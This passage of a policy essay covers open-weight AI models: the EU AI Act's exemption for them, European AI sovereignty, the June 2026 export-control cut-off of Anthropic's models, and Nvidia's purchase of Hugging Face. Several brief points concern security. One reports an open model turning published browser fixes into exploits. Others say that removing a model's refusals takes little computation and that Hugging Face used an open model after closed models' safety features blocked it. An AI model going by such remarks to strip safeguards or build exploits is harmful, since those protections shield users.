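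Delangue's reply to SaferAI, which The Next Web also reported, was about defenders, and his own company's use of GLM-5.2 in July supports his argument. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. But attackers and defenders do not benefit equally. In October, Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Even after defenders have found and fixed a flaw, users are exposed until the update reaches them.

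This evidence is a poor argument against the exemption in Article 53(2), though. Without the exemption, GLM-5.3's developer would have to write technical documentation and appoint a European representative, and neither would stop anyone from misusing the model. For models as weak as BLOOM, the risk that critics describe is small and the exemption does the public little harm. The evidence is much more relevant to the rules for systemic risk, which have at least three weaknesses when applied to open models.

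- **Training computation is an imperfect sign of danger.** DeepSeek's V3, a strong open-weight model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities, but it has to notice the model and act, by which time people may have copied it widely.
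- **Orders to withdraw a model come too late.** The Commission can have a model taken off the market, but it cannot retrieve the copies.
- **Removing safeguards takes little computing.** Someone who strips the refusals from a model like Llama 3.1 405B would use far less than a third of its original training computation. The Commission's rough test would therefore not make that person a provider, even though the change could increase the risk considerably.

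Under the guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by arguing that safeguards make a powerful model safe. This rule is sensible for any model, and especially for one whose users can remove the safeguards.

### Too vague, or too narrow

Advocates of openness complain instead that the Act sets too low a standard for it. inno3, a French consultancy, argues that the law's minimal definition does not guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to reproduce a model, and so invites "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the training code and detailed information about the data, and it allows no restrictions on use. BLOOM does not meet this definition because its licence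 restricts how the model can be used.

The Commission's guidelines address part of this complaint. They exclude licences like Llama's, which inno3 had given as an example of open washing, and every provider must still publish a summary of the training data. But the Act only determines who gets the exemption, and does not stop a company from advertising a restricted model as open source. A model can also qualify if its developer keeps the training data secret apart from the summary, and then nobody could trace a bias to its source the way the journalist investigating Lensa did. Requiring developers to publish the data itself would fix this, but it would exclude many who train on copyrighted or personal material they have no right to republish. A better compromise might be to require open developers to publish their test results and a description of their training, which would be a small burden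 and fill the main gap the exemption leaves.

Businesses can object that the exemption is too narrow for anyone who needs to earn money. A start-up that gives its model to researchers but charges companies for a licence loses the exemption completely, even if both groups receive the same weights and documentation. The public learns as much about that model as about a free one, so transparency does not justify treating them differently. A better reason is that a firm with paying customers can usually afford to document its product, and those customers need the information. The firm also loses little, because below the systemic-risk threshold the exemption only spares it from preparing two sets of documents and, if it is foreign, from paying for a representative.

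## European AI sovereignty, the Paris summit and the sale to Nvidia

Delangue argues that open models give sovereignty to the people who download them, because nobody abroad can switch the models off. This argument is separate from the AI Act's rules, which set out the obligations of open-model publishers to regulators. He has mostly made the argument to American interviewers, about companies and countries in general.

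### From owning a model to leading in AI

In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, an AI newsletter, Delangue said the seller of a closed model can dictate terms, raise the price, retire the model, or alter it so quietly that customers can't tell why their results got worse. A customer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids these problems and keeps its data in-house. It can also train the model further on that data, a skill Delangue expects to matter more as AI makes ordinary software easy to build. In a Bloomberg interview that June, *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), he called this owning AI rather than renting it.

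This part of the argument is sound for anyone who already has a copy of an open model and the computers to run it. But Delangue told Turing Post that 99% of AI work still went to large closed models, probably because they were easier to start with. He hoped the share would fall to about 5%. When the interviewer mentioned the view that open models might never catch up, he objected that this was like comparing an engine with a car, because a closed service adds tools and sometimes several models. His objection is fair, but a ministry that needs a complete service would have to build the rest of it around an open model.

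Delangue also argues that sharing makes AI affordable for those who could not pay for it alone. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025), he contrasts American labs, which each pay for similar training, with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which spread the cost by publishing their models. A small European company that adapts a published model shares in that saving.

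BLOOM was an early European attempt to build an open large language model. France's national research centre, CNRS, and its supercomputing agency, GENCI, gave the BigScience project computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer worth about €3 million by the project's estimate. Training took almost four months in 2022 and produced a model covering 46 human languages, which anyone in Europe could download and keep. But BigScience trained it on 384 Nvidia chips, so even this publicly funded model depended on American hardware. Keeping up also soon required far more computation. Two years later, Meta used about a hundred times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B.

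Delangue goes further and says that a country that leads in open source can lead in AI as a whole. He was speaking to Turing Post about the United States, and his example was the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which Google had published. Openness did spread the ability to build such models, but Chinese labs built on the transformer too. If a European company published the world's best model, its American and Chinese competitors could use it the next day. Publishing does benefit the publisher in some ways, and Delangue named the French AI company Mistral as an example. Still, the argument that openness would make Europe independent is stronger than the argument that it would put Europe in the lead.

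### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Three weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model, which gave advocates of openness a strong example. About 60 countries signed a closing statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that his government wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, though much of the money was to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield.

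Delangue does not appear to have helped organise the summit. The launch most closely tied to Hugging Face was the AI Energy Score, which the company developed with Salesforce, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. Sasha Luccioni, Hugging Face's climate researcher, led the company's work on it. The test runs models on the same tasks and the same type of Nvidia chip, measures the electricity they use, and rates each from one to five stars. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but the developer of a closed model has to run the test and share the result. The score is a practical example of Delangue's point about transparency, though it has little to do with sovereignty.

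Other organisations led three related launches:

- **Current AI** funds datasets and open tools that serve the public interest. It started with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.
- **ROOST** develops free, open-source tools for online safety, such as software to detect child sexual abuse material. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among its first backers.
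- **The Coalition for Sustainable AI** brought together about a hundred governments, companies and other bodies to reduce the environmental harm from AI. France started it with two UN agencies.

Current AI is the closest of these to Delangue's argument because it funds things that any country can use and keep. Its starting budget was less than 0.5% of the sum Macron announced for French AI, most of which was for data centres.

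### French in Brussels, American in Washington

Hugging Face describes itself to European officials as French and American, with values aligned with Europe's. But Delangue told the House committee in 2023 that the company was based in the United States and that open-source AI was closely aligned with American values and interests.

On a charitable reading, both descriptions are accurate and the company, like most international firms, stresses whichever one its audience cares about. Ossowski (2026) writes in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that half of Hugging Face's employees are in Paris, although an employee told the Reuters Institute, in *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, that about 40% of the team was in Europe. The company also asks for similar rules on both sides of the Atlantic, ones that leave room for open developers.

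A critic could reply that the two audiences want incompatible things, since American officials want other countries to rely on American technology and European officials want to rely on it less. Open models might reduce Europe's dependence and help American companies at the same time, but they can't give both sides the lead. Hugging Face has little reason to point this out to either side. The criticism has more force against what the company says about national leadership than against its case for letting people run their own models, which benefits users in both places.

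### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found this impractical on a shared cloud service and switched the models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. Access returned on 1 July, the American legal publication Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

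Losing a supplier's best models for nearly three weeks is a serious problem for a company that has built its product on them. A company running a downloaded model would not have been affected. Hugging Face benefited from GLM-5.2 in the same way in July, although safety features, not a government, had stopped it from using the closed models.

The French response was mostly about building more in Europe. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, the deputy Xavier Albertini asked what France could rely on if a foreign power cut off access again. He wanted France to control the whole chain, including electricity, computers, chips and models. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, promised more investment and said that a French company, ChapsVision, would replace the American firm Palantir at France's domestic intelligence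 agency. Neither man mentioned open models. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, treated the cut-off as part of a longer trend and called for "increased and open European digital autonomy". Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Europe had plenty of strategies and plans but lacked the technology to go with them.

When Bloomberg asked Delangue about the episode on 29 June, he partly defended the US government's policy, even though it was the best recent evidence for his sovereignty argument. He said it was fair for the government to seek more transparency about such models, and that its handling of Anthropic was "not unfair overall". He did not mention the foreign customers who had lost access. He was concerned that the government might extend similar constraints to start-ups and universities.

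No open model was as good as Mythos 5 in June, so a European security team that needed its abilities had no complete substitute. Open models give users a fallback if they lose access to a model like Mythos 5, but the fallback may be less capable.

### Chinese models and American chips

Most of the best open models come from China. In May 2026, in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble* (2026), Delangue called China the strongest contributor to open source and said that American start-ups and universities mostly used its models. *Clem Delangue* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), a summary of his TechCrunch interview that July, gives the Chinese share of downloads as 41%. Downloads are a rough measure, because one automated system can fetch the same model many times.

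In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and found that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Europe is further behind, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Mistral publishes general-purpose open-weight models but does not compete at the frontier.

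A downloaded Chinese model is safer to rely on than a Chinese online service, but its developer still chose what it learned. In late 2024 Delangue warned on a French podcast that a chatbot built in China would answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre differently from one built in France or the United States. He worried that a dominant China could spread cultural attitudes that Western countries might not want. Users can remove some of this bias with further training, if they know to look for it. They also depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing models. If the best labs stopped releasing new models openly, European users would keep the old ones but gradually fall behind.

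Chips are a harder problem, since even Mistral's own computing service, which it promotes as sovereign infrastructure, runs on 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to the blog post *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026). Europe has some influence because Nvidia's manufacturers need machines from the Dutch company ASML, but those machines do not give a European ministry chips it can use. An American ban on new sales would leave existing data centres working but make them very difficult to expand.

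These dependencies differ mainly in how quickly a withdrawal would hurt:

| What a European user relies on | Where the leading supplier is | What happens if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model over the internet | United States | Access ends immediately |
| Downloaded open model | China | The copy still works, but there are no new versions |
| AI chips | United States | Installed chips still work, but replacements are hard to get |
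| Hugging Face's platform | United States | Saved copies still work, but users need another source for the rest |

Open models move a user from the first row to the second, which gives a government or company time to find an alternative. Delangue is right that this is worth having, but Europe would still need its own chips and developers to gain the control over the whole chain that Albertini asked for.

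### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The figure is a joke about the company's name, because the hugging-face emoji is character number 129,303 in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, and that developers could build on Hugging Face and deploy models through it using any cloud or type of chip, without needing Nvidia's hardware.

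The Financial Times had reported that Hugging Face refused an earlier investment offer from Nvidia. According to Forlini's account of that report, Nvidia offered $500 million in 2025 at a $7 billion valuation. The founders declined because Nvidia would have become the largest minority shareholder and they wanted the platform to stay independent. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO says Hugging Face will remain an open platform* adds that executives told the Financial Times in January 2026 that neutrality was the source of Hugging Face's strength. Delangue has not confirmed the offer and said reports about the company's fundraising could be far from reality.

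If the report is right, the founders refused to sell a stake of about 7% to protect their independence, then sold the whole company a year later at nearly twice the valuation. Delangue said they had refused many offers over the years but that "the planets aligned" in the summer of 2026. He wanted to reach 100 million people building AI and thought Nvidia's support would get the company there faster. Huang wrote that Delangue had come to him. The CEOInterviews.AI profile *Clement Delangue* reports that the three founders will join Nvidia and continue to run Hugging Face independently.

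Money may also have mattered. *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue above $100 million in July. But earlier that year Delangue had told Turing Post that he hoped paid services would help the company "become profitable", which suggests that it was not yet profitable. In the same interview, he warned that taking more money could bring pressure to go in certain directions.

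#### Nvidia's interest in open models

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep open models plentiful. Forlini points out that large customers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips, so Nvidia sees the companies that run open models as an important source of future sales. The introduction to a March CNBC interview, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab* (2026), describes the strategy as giving away software and earning money from the hardware that runs it. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang and Delangue had also joined more than twenty other companies that year in signing a letter urging the US government to support open models.

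Nvidia has much less reason to help open models run well on other companies' chips. Hartford, the developer of Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers library was the gatekeeper for new models and that Nvidia's ownership would create an incentive to favour Nvidia. The company could keep all of Huang's promises, and new models might still work on its chips from the first day but on a rival's only some weeks later. That would be a particular problem for Europe if it ever developed competitive AI chips, because those chips would need the library's support.

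Some commentators think the sale will help Europe. Grebenchtchikova's *How the Nvidia-Hugging Face deal has opened Europe's path* calls it a huge win for the EU and a path to greater digital sovereignty. Ossowski is more cautious but says open models could let governments host customised systems locally, if they hire enough experts. Most of these benefits come from open models that Europeans could download before the sale. Nvidia might make the platform more reliable, but it would supply both the chips and the main catalogue of models to run on them.

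The sale has less effect on legal control, because Hugging Face was already an American corporation and the US government could have ordered it to remove a Chinese model or block foreign users. Whoever owns the company, European governments could prepare for such an order by keeping copies of models in a public archive. A model the size of BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a thousand of them would fit in a single rack of disks. Copying everything would be much more expensive, since Hugging Face said in May that it had added two petabytes in one week, enough for more than 5,000 models of that size, but most users need only a small part of the catalogue.

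#### The reviews and Huang's departure

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The questions are part of a broader investigation that began under President Biden. It also covers Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers, according to 鲍's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. That purchase raised a similar worry about access to software that Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep the software open. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

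France has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia, but no European authority appears to have announced a review of the Hugging Face purchase. The EU's merger rules may not apply automatically. Even their lower threshold normally requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales of more than €100 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are not much more than that. A national authority can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the European Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run efficiently, and the Commission approved the purchase without conditions.

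A review could help Europe even if it did not stop the sale, because regulators can turn a company's promises into binding conditions. So far the pledge of openness rests on a blog post by Huang, who left Nvidia's leadership in November. Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reported that Delangue called Huang's departure a sad day, and that there were doubts about whether Nvidia would keep supporting open-source AI. Delangue reaffirmed his own commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). The sale was still pending at that point, and Nvidia had said it expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.
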